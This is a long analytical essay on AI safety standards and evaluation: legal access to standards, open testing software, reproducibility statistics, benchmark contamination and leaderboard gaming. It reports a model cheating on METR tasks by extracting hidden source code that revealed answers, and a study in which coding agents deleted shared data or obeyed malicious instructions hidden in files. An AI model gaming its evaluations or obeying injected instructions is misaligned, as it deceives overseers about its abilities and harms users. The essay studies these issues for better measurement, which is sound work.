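Reading is the least demanding of the four freedoms, but standards bodies have fought hard to restrict it. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal documents online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice of the European Union overruled the Commission. The court held that such standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The same reasoning should cover harmonised standards under the AI Act.

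Access has worked less smoothly in practice. The European Commission (2025) missed its legal deadline for answering one request, then sent the applicant to a website that required an EU login. For one standard on environmental labels, it had only the cover and foreword in English.

The judgment also left the rules on copying unchanged. According to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), CEN and CENELEC insisted that copyright could still limit how people reproduced or used the documents. The applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of European standardisation. So far the standards bodies' view looks more accurate, since Europeans have gained a right to read these texts but not to publish altered versions.

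In December 2024, ISO and the IEC asked the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision to release their international standards (Case T-631/24). According to *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they argue that the 2024 judgment concerned only European harmonised standards, and that the Commission took their property without fair compensation. They also object that the decision would release the documents to anyone in the world, including people not subject to EU law. The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet. The outcome matters for AI because JTC 21 can adopt ISO and IEC texts directly.

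A dispute about cigarettes has since weakened the first of those arguments. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that these methods were unrealistic because they did not take enough account of how smokers cover part of the filter when they hold a cigarette. A Rotterdam court agreed. The Dutch public health institute had found that more intense testing could put nearly every filter cigarette on the Dutch market over the limits, as Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist* reports.

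The higher Dutch court asked the Court of Justice whether the foundation could insist on another method. The answer came on 21 April 2026 in case C-155/24, which the CJEU's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) summarises. People must have free access to ISO standards to which such a directive refers, and the EU must bear the cost. But the foundation had in fact had access to the standards, so it could not rely on a different method. The Dutch court then ruled against it, according to the campaign site TabakNee in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*

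This is probably the clearest example of the difference between reading a standard and forking it. The foundation could read the method, explain its flaws and point to a stricter one, but none of this changed which cigarettes were legal. Requiring a single method makes sense, because a limit means little if each side measures differently. But it means that only the standard's owner and the legislature can fix a bad method. If an AI law named a refusal test that missed half-answers, a university's better version would be useful evidence for changing the law, but it could not be used to contest a certificate issued under that law.

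CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and noted that the court had again declined to rule on copyright. An American court has gone somewhat further. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, three standards organisations sued the same non-profit for posting their standards online. One was the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code the steel companies had tried to control. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that free posting of standards that governments had incorporated into law was generally fair use, an exception to copyright. As CircleID's *Recent Advancements in the Rights to Public Knowledge* points out, the court did not settle what other rights the organisations keep. The decision lets a non-profit republish the legally binding text, but it doesn't clearly allow anyone to sell a revised code or copy a standard that no law has adopted.

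### Who would pay for free standards

Standards bodies reply that selling standards pays for their work. Harmonised standards are in high demand, and Lewis and colleagues note that the income helps the bodies convene experts and check quality. Olia Kanevskaia makes a similar point about the European organisations in *Is it really all about the money?*, her commentary on the 2024 judgment. If free access removed that income, somebody else would have to pay, or the bodies would hold fewer meetings and do less checking.

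There is little evidence, at least in the United States, that standards bodies lose much money when their standards are posted for free. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about fifteen years, and the appeals court noted that the plaintiffs had produced no economic analysis showing harm. ASTM's sales had grown over the period. A standards body can also publish for free from the start. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has put more than 60,000 standards online without charge, by CircleID's count, and such bodies rely on money from participants. This model solves the access problem but puts independence at some risk, because a committee that depends on its members' fees may find it harder to disappoint its largest members.

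In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would make standards developed under EU law free to access in online repositories. The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*, from the Romanian outlet Gândul, reports that about 3,650 of Europe's 27,000 standards would become free. That is about 14% of the standards, but they could account for a much larger share of sales if they are the ones companies most need to buy.

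Free access to a standard doesn't give anyone a seat on the committee that writes it. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), from small-business groups, supports the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation for small firms. The inquiry into JTC 21 has also progressed since the spring. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, presses the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

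### Open software for testing AI

AI evaluators already share a good deal of open software. Anyone can read, use and fork the code of three of the best-known packages, but different kinds of institution maintain them.

| Package | Licence | Maintainer | Main support | Forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | MIT | UK AI Security Institute, with the non-profit Meridian Labs | British government | No major rival; others mostly write extensions |
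| lm-evaluation-harness | MIT | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | Donations and grants, some from AI companies | Hugging Face's leaderboard version; lmms-eval |
| HELM | Apache 2.0 | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | University and research grants | No major rival; specialised tests mostly stay in the project |

Developers seem to have forked EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness more to adapt it to their own needs than to challenge EleutherAI. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used its own modified copy for the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024, so anyone trying to reproduce a score there needed that copy. Another group made lmms-eval to test models that handle images and video. Neither fork shows that the threat of forking changed how EleutherAI behaved, though EleutherAI may still listen to users partly because they could leave.

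Outsiders can suggest changes to all three packages, but the maintainers decide what to accept, and users have no formal vote. The freedom to fork is therefore most valuable as a safeguard. If a British government lost interest in Inspect, or wanted it to stop covering an awkward risk, others could continue developing the code. They would have to find the money and persuade evaluators to use their version, and they would not get the institute's access to unreleased models.

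The MIT and Apache licences also permit private forks. A developer can change how Inspect scores partial answers, run the modified version internally and publish only the score. A stricter open-source licence wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because such licences usually require people to share changes only when they distribute the software or offer it as a service. Buyers and certifiers would have to demand the exact version, the settings and any changes along with the score.

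### NIST's zero drafts

Open software has no obvious route into the formal standards that laws tend to cite, but NIST has been trying to build one. In March 2025 it began a pilot in which it writes preliminary standards, called "zero drafts", with help from anyone who wants to comment. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes the planned draft on testing and evaluating AI. People could email comments for the first full draft until 12 September 2025, and their submissions became part of the public record. NIST would then revise the draft and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States on the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI.

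People without the time or money for committee work can influence a standard before its structure is fixed by commenting on NIST's drafts. The drafts should also be easy to fork, because American copyright law does not protect works by federal employees. But if ISO and the IEC take up the text, it enters their usual process, and the finished standard will normally carry their copyright and a price. NIST does not expect to maintain the text, and says it will have no more influence than any other contributor to a national body. A later committee could therefore undo changes made in response to public comments.

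Companies can use the open stage too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by large AI developers, asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models and to draw on the Forum's own technical reports. It also wanted the standard to cover "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. This measure is often sensible, but a model will look safer if the tester compares it with a dangerous alternative. Because the Forum's letter is public, critics can dispute its requests and later check whether the draft followed them, which Hydrolevel could not do with the letter its rival helped to plan.

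Even a completely successful zero draft would not give a laboratory a method for arriving at 98%. NIST plans a general framework with definitions and advice on choosing methods, because it thinks the field is changing too fast for detailed technical rules.

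## How far safety test results can be reproduced

Even if a standard settled how to measure the hospital's refusal rate, two honest laboratories using it to test the same model would probably get different numbers. If the difference is usually small, it hardly matters who runs the test, and a second laboratory can expose a bad certificate. If it is large, a university that gets 91% where the certifier got 98% may only have found that the two work differently.

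### The laboratory effect

Chemists and engineers have studied this kind of disagreement for decades. ISO 5725, the standard they use for it, treats each test result as a sum:

result = true mean + laboratory effect + run error

The run error changes every time a laboratory repeats the test. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next. The laboratory effect is the same for all of one laboratory's runs but differs between laboratories. It might come from a stricter grader, or from a limit that cuts off long answers before the model reaches the dangerous part. The true mean is the average that all laboratories using the method would get in the long run. It is "true" only for that method, because a flaw in the method, such as counting half-answers as refusals, affects every laboratory's results.

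If laboratory effects and run errors are independent, their variances add up:

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

Here σ_r is the standard deviation of repeated runs at one laboratory (repeatability), σ_L is the standard deviation of the laboratory effects, and σ_R is the standard deviation of single results from different laboratories (reproducibility).

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 percentage points within a laboratory (σ_r) and 4 between laboratories (σ_L). The combined standard deviation (σ_R) is then √(9 + 16), or 5 points. If two laboratories each run the test once, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7.1 points, so 95% of such differences fall within about 14 points. Two runs at the same laboratory would usually fall within about 8 points of each other.

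Spreading test runs across laboratories reduces error more than repeating them at one laboratory. If one laboratory averages nine runs, the run error falls from 3 points to 1, but the 4-point laboratory effect remains, so the standard deviation only falls from 5 to √(16 + 1), or about 4.1. Averaging one run from each of nine laboratories takes the same number of runs and reduces the standard deviation to about 1.7.

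A lone certifier therefore can't detect its own laboratory effect, because all nine of its runs contain the same one. From those runs it would calculate a standard error of 1 point, and it could in good faith publish a score of 88%, plus or minus 2, when the real margin is about plus or minus 8. Having only one laboratory creates this problem even if that laboratory is competent and incorruptible.

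Supporters of a single certifier can reasonably argue that it might rank models better than several competing laboratories, even if every score it gave were wrong. If the laboratory effect shifts every model's score by the same amount, it cancels out when one laboratory compares two models. The difference between the two scores would then have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, compared with 7.1 if each model went to a different laboratory. But a laboratory's methods may suit some models better than others, and then the effect doesn't cancel.

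If an open standard leaves prompts, settings and the harness to each laboratory, the laboratory effects will be larger. Doubling σ_L to 8 raises σ_R to about 8.5, and two laboratories could then differ by about 24 points while both followed the standard. Anyone could investigate why, but only if both laboratories had published their choices.

The laboratory effect can't be estimated from one laboratory's results, so several laboratories have to test the same model several times each. Suppose four laboratories each do five runs and get averages of 79, 82, 85 and 90, while runs within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the four averages is 22. Run error contributes about 1.8 (9/5) to this, and the remaining 20 or so comes from differences between laboratories, so σ_L is about 4.5. With only four laboratories, this estimate is rough.

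### What it does to a pass mark

Suppose a regulator wants models to score at least 80, and an unsafe model has a true mean of 76. With the original figures (σ_r = 3, σ_L = 4) and normally distributed errors, the model's chance of passing depends heavily on how the regulator spends its testing budget.

| Evidence | Standard deviation | Chance that the unsafe model scores 80 or more | Pass mark needed to be stricter |
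|---|---|---|---|
| One run at one laboratory | 5.0 | 21% | 88.2 |
| Nine runs at one laboratory | 4.1 | 17% | 86.8 |
| One run at each of three laboratories | 2.9 | 8% | 84.7 |
| One run at each of nine laboratories | 1.7 | 1% | 82.7 |

The last column gives the pass mark at which a model with a true mean of exactly 80 would pass only 5% of the time. Raising the mark this way protects the public, but more good models fail. With one run and a pass mark of 88.2, a model whose true mean is 85 would fail about three times in four.

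The 21% in the first row is close to the error rate assumed earlier for certification shopping, so honest laboratories following the same standard could make that many mistakes because their results vary. A developer would gain less from going back to one laboratory three times than from trying three laboratories, because the laboratory effect would stay the same.

These numbers are invented and don't fit a 98% refusal rate very well. A score that close to 100% has little room to rise, so its errors would be smaller and lopsided. Real values of σ_r and σ_L have to come from experiments, and most experiments so far have measured only part of the variation.

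### Twenty-three runs of one test

The best measurement of run error comes from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), which reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench with the same model and setup. The test has 95 tasks that require a model to use outside software tools, and another model grades the results. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

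This variation reflects repeatability, since the laboratory and method stayed the same, and it is already larger than the total variation in the example above. Two single runs could differ by about 15 points, and reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 29 runs. The spread is about what we would see if the model had an independent 69% chance of passing each task on each run, which would give a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

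Some of the variation comes from the model being tested, which doesn't do the same thing every time. The grading also varies. On every run, the grader writes a new list of what a good answer to each task must contain, then judges the answer against it. The same work can therefore pass or fail depending on how strict the list is. The test comes with steps written by people, but the software uses them only if the grader fails to produce a list. Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't repeatedly grade a fixed set of answers, so their experiment can't show how much of the 5.4 points a fixed list would remove.

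Consistent grades could still be wrong. Three experts read the full records of the 95 tasks in one run and disagreed with the official verdict on 29. Across four tool-use tests, they disagreed with 92 of 496 verdicts. The researchers had some interest in finding faults in other tests because they were introducing their own, which agreed with experts 95.5% of the time on a different set of tasks. The 23 scores are less open to that suspicion because anyone with the software can repeat the exercise.

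### One model in three packages

Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, the three open packages described earlier, all offer versions of the same well-known tests. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through all three with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and by up to 22.7 points on BBQ, which tests for social bias.

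The packages measured different things, so these differences of about 20 points aren't purely laboratory effects. lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. HELM joined each answer to the question before ranking them, while Inspect compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Each package also drew its own 300 questions. Different questions would rarely account for more than about 10 of the points, so most of the gap probably comes from the packages, but Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much each particular cause contributed.

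The experiment is good evidence that the name of a test doesn't identify a method. A law that required "a TruthfulQA score" without saying how to compute it would let a developer choose among these scores. The experiment is weak evidence about how much laboratories differ when they follow the same method.

The main experiment ran three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on five tests in a single harness. It varied the prompt wording, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. All the settings came from existing practice or published research, so a reasonable evaluator could have chosen any of them.

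These choices changed the rankings. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, the three models came out in all six possible orders across the combinations of settings, though one order appeared only at the setting that made answers most random. On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 combinations ranked one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority.

Fixing the scoring method helped in some cases, but nobody could have known in advance which settings mattered for which test. Across the 12 combinations of settings that compared answer probabilities, the order of the models on TruthfulQA never changed. On ToxiGen, a test about implicit hate speech, 42% of those combinations ranked one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority.

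Li and colleagues also give a formula for pass marks. If a model passes under a share *p* of *n* combinations of settings, the share of pairs of combinations that disagree is 2*n*/(*n* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*). Even if a model passes under 40 of 48 combinations, two evaluators who chose different combinations at random would reach different verdicts 28% of the time.

These results make it less likely that a single certifier's laboratory effect cancels out when models are compared. Interactions between factors, such as a prompt that suits one model better than another, accounted for 41% to 54% of the variation in scores where the models wrote free answers. A certifier that always used the same settings would publish a stable ranking, but another reasonable choice of settings might reverse it. However, the models were small and compressed to run on consumer hardware, and the researchers picked the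 settings by hand. Larger models' scores may vary less with the settings, or may differ from each other by more than the settings can change them.

### Coding agents in three harnesses

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results with larger models in *SABER*. They placed 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in sandboxed software projects and recorded whether the models did anything harmful, such as deleting shared data or following malicious instructions hidden in a file. To see whether the harness mattered, they gave all 13 models the same 100 tasks in three harnesses, with the same starting conditions and grading.

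The average rate of harmful violations was 70.5% in the paper's own harness and about 68% in each of the others. The model rankings were also similar, with correlations between 0.825 and 0.890 for each pair of harnesses (1 would mean identical rankings). That is probably good enough to separate the safest few models from the worst, but models ranked close together could still swap places.

The average is stable across harnesses only because Hu and colleagues leave out runs in which the model proved incapable, meaning that it failed at the task or refused although a safe way to do it existed. Leaving these runs out is sensible, because a model shouldn't get credit for safety when it merely fails. But their average share was 11.3% in the first harness and 21% to 22% in the other two. When every run is counted, the share that ended in harm works out at about 62% in the first harness and 52%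 to 53% in the others. So with the same models and tasks, changing the harness makes almost no difference to the harm rate if incapable runs are excluded, but a difference of about ten points if they are included. A standard with a pass mark would have to specify whether to include them.

One team ran all three harnesses with one grader, so the study leaves out most of what would differ between real laboratories.

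### How the harness and the scoring rule can move a result

Hu and colleagues didn't test a harness a developer had built for its own model, which could matter more. For example, a model might score 60% in a neutral harness, which works the same way for every company's model, and 95% in one its developer designed to help it keep track of a long task.

Both scores would be valid. The 60%, from a neutral harness, is fairer for comparing models, while the 95% shows what the model can do with the best available support. The higher figure is often the relevant one for safety tests of dangerous abilities, since a determined attacker won't limit himself to a neutral harness. A standard that didn't specify the harness would permit both results, even though they are 35 points apart.

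The scoring rule can also change a result after the model has finished its tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

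| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same data, and METR considers none of them robust. METR published them under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure seems reasonable, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so the rule could understate its ability. Leaving those tasks out removes much of the evidence about the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

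A second laboratory with METR's logs and definition of cheating could check how METR classified each attempt without running the model. If it had only the published figure of 11.3 hours, it couldn't tell whether a different result came from the model, its own harness or a more lenient definition of cheating.

### Safety tests that need repair before they run

A laboratory can't reproduce a safety test result if the test's code won't run. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code from 31 papers that introduced tests of jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination and were published between November 2022 and November 2024. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads. Two doctoral researchers tried each repository independently, with a limit of four hours, and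 the study kept the better outcome.

Only 39% of the 31 papers came with code that ran without changes. Four had no public repository, and among the other 27 the share was about 44%. After repairs, 68% of all 31 papers had code that ran. The problems were usually mundane, such as code that relied on a folder on its author's computer or on an older version of a software library. The researchers found no clear improvement over the two years.

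These repairs can unintentionally create a laboratory effect, because two laboratories may fix the same broken program differently and both report results under its name. Chu and colleagues make this argument but didn't measure how much the repairs changed the scores. Many repairs, such as correcting a folder name, wouldn't change them at all, while replacing a retired grading model could change them a lot. The study also covers research code, and a certifier with paying clients would presumably maintain its software better.

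### What a laboratory has to fix and record

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and portability as how easily and consistently different institutions can run a test. A laboratory could meet the first definition with private code and still get results that differ widely and systematically from those of other laboratories. Laboratories also need to share their code and settings for their results to agree.

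*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains the most official list of what should accompany a test result. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the European Union, Britain, the United States and Japan. The list below combines its advice for third-party evaluators with lessons from the experiments above.

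| Fix or record | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and the company hosting it | Hosts can compress the same model differently or limit how much text it reads |
| Safeguards on or off | A filter may block a request that the model itself would have answered |
| Questions and full prompts, with version numbers | Two laboratories use different wording under the same test name |
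| Randomness, reasoning effort and maximum answer length | The model answers more cautiously, thinks for longer or gets cut off |
| Harness, tools, time limits and exact code version | The model fails at a task it could do elsewhere |
| Scoring rule, treatment of cheating, grading model and its instructions | The same answer passes in one laboratory and fails in another |
| Number of attempts and how to combine them | One dangerous answer in ten counts as a failure or disappears in an average |
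| Complete logs, including the grader's | Nobody can rescore the answers or find the cause of a discrepancy |

Fixing every detail of a test makes laboratories agree, but it doesn't make the test a good one. The Network's guidance says scoring should always be the same for every model, while prompts and settings may need to vary to find out what each model can do. A poor result from a prompt that doesn't suit a model is weak evidence about that model's abilities. But if laboratories can tune their prompts, differences in how well they do so become part of the laboratory effect. The guidance tries to control this by telling evaluators to tune on one set of questions, report results on another, and record every change.

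It also recommends confidence intervals, but an interval calculated from one laboratory's runs leaves out the laboratory effect. It suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies, to detect when the host is running the model badly. This check is useful, but a laboratory that looks for errors only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to end up agreeing, which would make the results look more reproducible than they are.

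The guidance also doesn't cover the hospital's question. It applies to automated tests of what models can do, and excludes tests of refusals, AI agents and how models tend to behave. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that it doesn't explain how to interpret results either. So it can help a certifier produce a score that others can check, but not decide whether 98% is good enough. The Network plans more guidance, particularly on agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

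Current reporting falls far short of even a minimal version of the list. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models into a common format. It checked whether each result came with the temperature (the setting for randomness) and the maximum answer length and, for agents, also the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' reports contained none of the basic fields, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

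Some of this information may exist in papers or logs that the database didn't capture, so the 96.5% describes only the records it collected. But the minimum is very low. A result could meet it without identifying the hardware or the random seed, the number that lets a computer repeat the same random choices.

Evaluation Cards also shows how rarely anyone checks a result. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test. In 181 cases the researchers could compare scores from several organisations on the same measure, and in 94 of these (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. These gaps don't necessarily mean that the reports were wrong or dishonest. In the example at the start of this section, two honest laboratories would differ by more than 5 points 48% of the time, although the similarity to 52% is a coincidence because the example's numbers were chosen for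 easy arithmetic. Reuel and colleagues apply the same threshold to every test and ignore random variation, so they can't separate noise from real disagreement.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The Network's members are well placed to measure laboratory effects because they have their own evaluators and already test models together. They first ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024, then tested models in several languages and, in 2025, AI agents. These exercises mainly aimed to improve the testing methods rather than grade the models.

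These exercises help find practical problems, such as a grading model that judges one language less reliably than another, but they are less useful for estimating σ_L. In the multilingual work, institutes mostly took responsibility for their own languages. If Japan's result differs from France's, the design can't separate the effect of the laboratory from that of the language.

A better design would have perhaps eight institutes each run the same test on the same frozen model five times, without seeing one another's results. They could do this in two rounds, first with the full instructions and then with only the short description that a typical paper provides. The first round would measure how much results differ between laboratories that follow a strict method, and the second how much more they differ when laboratories can choose their own settings. The institutes could use harmless questions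 to avoid sharing dangerous ones. AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for openness about methods while withholding such sensitive material.

If σ_L were small under the strict method, a regulator could allow many laboratories without making certificates much less comparable. If it stayed large, a single laboratory would give more consistent comparisons, but its scores would need an outside check even more. Nobody seems to have measured σ_L for an AI safety test, although the arguments for both positions depend partly on it.

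### When the model has changed or gone

Even a perfect record of a test doesn't help if the model is no longer available. Most people use frontier models through a developer's or cloud company's servers, and the company can change the software around the model or retire the model. The Network's guidance warns that results vary even with the temperature at zero, partly because of how a host groups requests together. It also warns that software bugs or heavy compression sometimes degrade the model a host serves, and that average scores may not make this obvious.

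If a university scores a model at 91% six months after the certifier scored it at 98%, the model may have changed in the meantime, even if its name on the developer's website hasn't. Every laboratory could partly address this by testing an open model alongside the hosted one, using a saved copy that it runs on its own computers. If the open model's score also drops, the laboratory's software or grader has probably changed. If only the hosted model's score drops, the cause is more likely to be the model or its host.

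Once the developer retires a model, outsiders can only rescore its old answers, and only if the certifier kept its logs. Rescoring can catch a bad scoring rule or a counting mistake, but it can't show whether the certifier's prompts were unusually easy or whether another run would have gone differently. A certifier could require the developer to keep the certified version available to evaluators for as long as the certificate lasts. The developer would have to pay for servers to run an old model, but otherwise nobody could repeat the test on the version the certificate names.

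## Keeping test questions secret while keeping methods open

A laboratory that publishes every prompt makes its test easier to reproduce, but also makes it easier for an unsafe model to pass. Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the internet, so a question that appears online may end up in the next model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This can happen without the developer intending to cheat. Suppose a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests it has never seen, but its training data included 60% of the official prompts together with suitable refusals. If it refuses all of those and 80% of the rest, it will score 92%, and the hospital will overestimate how safe it is.

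Some questions are also too dangerous to publish. Keeping questions secret helps with both problems, but then outsiders can't tell whether the questions are any good or whether the holder has shown them to a favoured developer.

### SWE-bench Verified, a public test

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to write the fix. The project's own tests then check whether the fix works. Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500. Scores on that set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

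One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Google's model reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so it could have leaked them, but a second model checked the worst cases for leaks. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, though it doesn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

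The other reason was bad tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One test rejected any fix that didn't contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the bug report. Those 82 problems are 16% of the full set, and OpenAI didn't audit the rest. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge couldn't score above about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so further gains might have come mostly from memorization.

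OpenAI had chosen the 500 problems itself and competes on the results, so it was hardly an outsider. But it worked from public material, so a university or a rival could repeat the audit and argue about individual problems. Public access still didn't produce a quick correction, since the audit came 18 months after the problem set came out.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. OpenAI has since audited that test as well. Much of the rise is probably real progress, but because the tasks are public, it is hard to tell how much.

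### FrontierMath, a private test

FrontierMath consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch then named OpenAI as the funder but didn't explain who owned the problems or could see them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was involved.

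None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. In a forum discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's associate director wrote that the two organisations had a verbal agreement against it. But outsiders had no way to check, and for a while Epoch didn't either. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on a holdout set. Epoch planned 50 problems for this set and would give OpenAI the statements but not the solutions. That is better than full access, although a developer with the statements could still hire mathematicians to solve the problems.

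Many of the problems turned out to contain errors. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, though Epoch assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version followed on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the final figure at 42%, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed.

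Secrecy didn't cause these mistakes, and the public coding test also had many. The errors in FrontierMath took about 19 months to come out, compared with 18 months for SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that publication alone doesn't get a test checked. Outsiders can now examine the disputed coding problems, but they have to trust Epoch about the 42% and the quality of the corrections because only 12 FrontierMath problems are public. Epoch deserves credit for announcing such an embarrassing number. A certifier that had already sold certificates based on those questions would have had a strong reason not to look for errors.

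### What a holder can do without leaking anything

A test's holder can favour a developer without showing it any of the questions. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) raise this concern about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models on private questions. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand in for the expert staff of two such companies. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of one small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged both copies' answers to 805 new questions.

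Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49% of the time. Neither copy had seen the questions, so the gap comes from the judges' preferences. Human experts may be more or less biased than the models standing in for them. But outsiders can regrade the test answers only if the company publishes them along with its questions.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

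Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions, which makes the test difficult to memorise. Members of the public type in their own prompts, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that a few large developers had advantages on the site that others lacked. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, as the paper acknowledges.

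The main complaint was that developers could enter unreleased versions under false names and never publish the scores of the ones they dropped. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues traced 27 such versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. To see how much extra attempts could help, they secretly entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

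LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It said that large companies entered more versions because they made more models, and that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped. By its analysis, choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

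The operators are probably right that the paper overstated the effect. Its simulated gains depend on an assumed spread in quality, and one version of the paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. New votes do correct a lucky score, but the overlapping margins of error don't really answer the complaint, because a developer with many attempts can exploit the noise until those votes arrive. The promise to "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions suggests that the old rules hadn't made this clear. Nobody disputes that developers could try repeatedly and leave failures unpublished, and buyers of certificates would face the same problem of hidden attempts.

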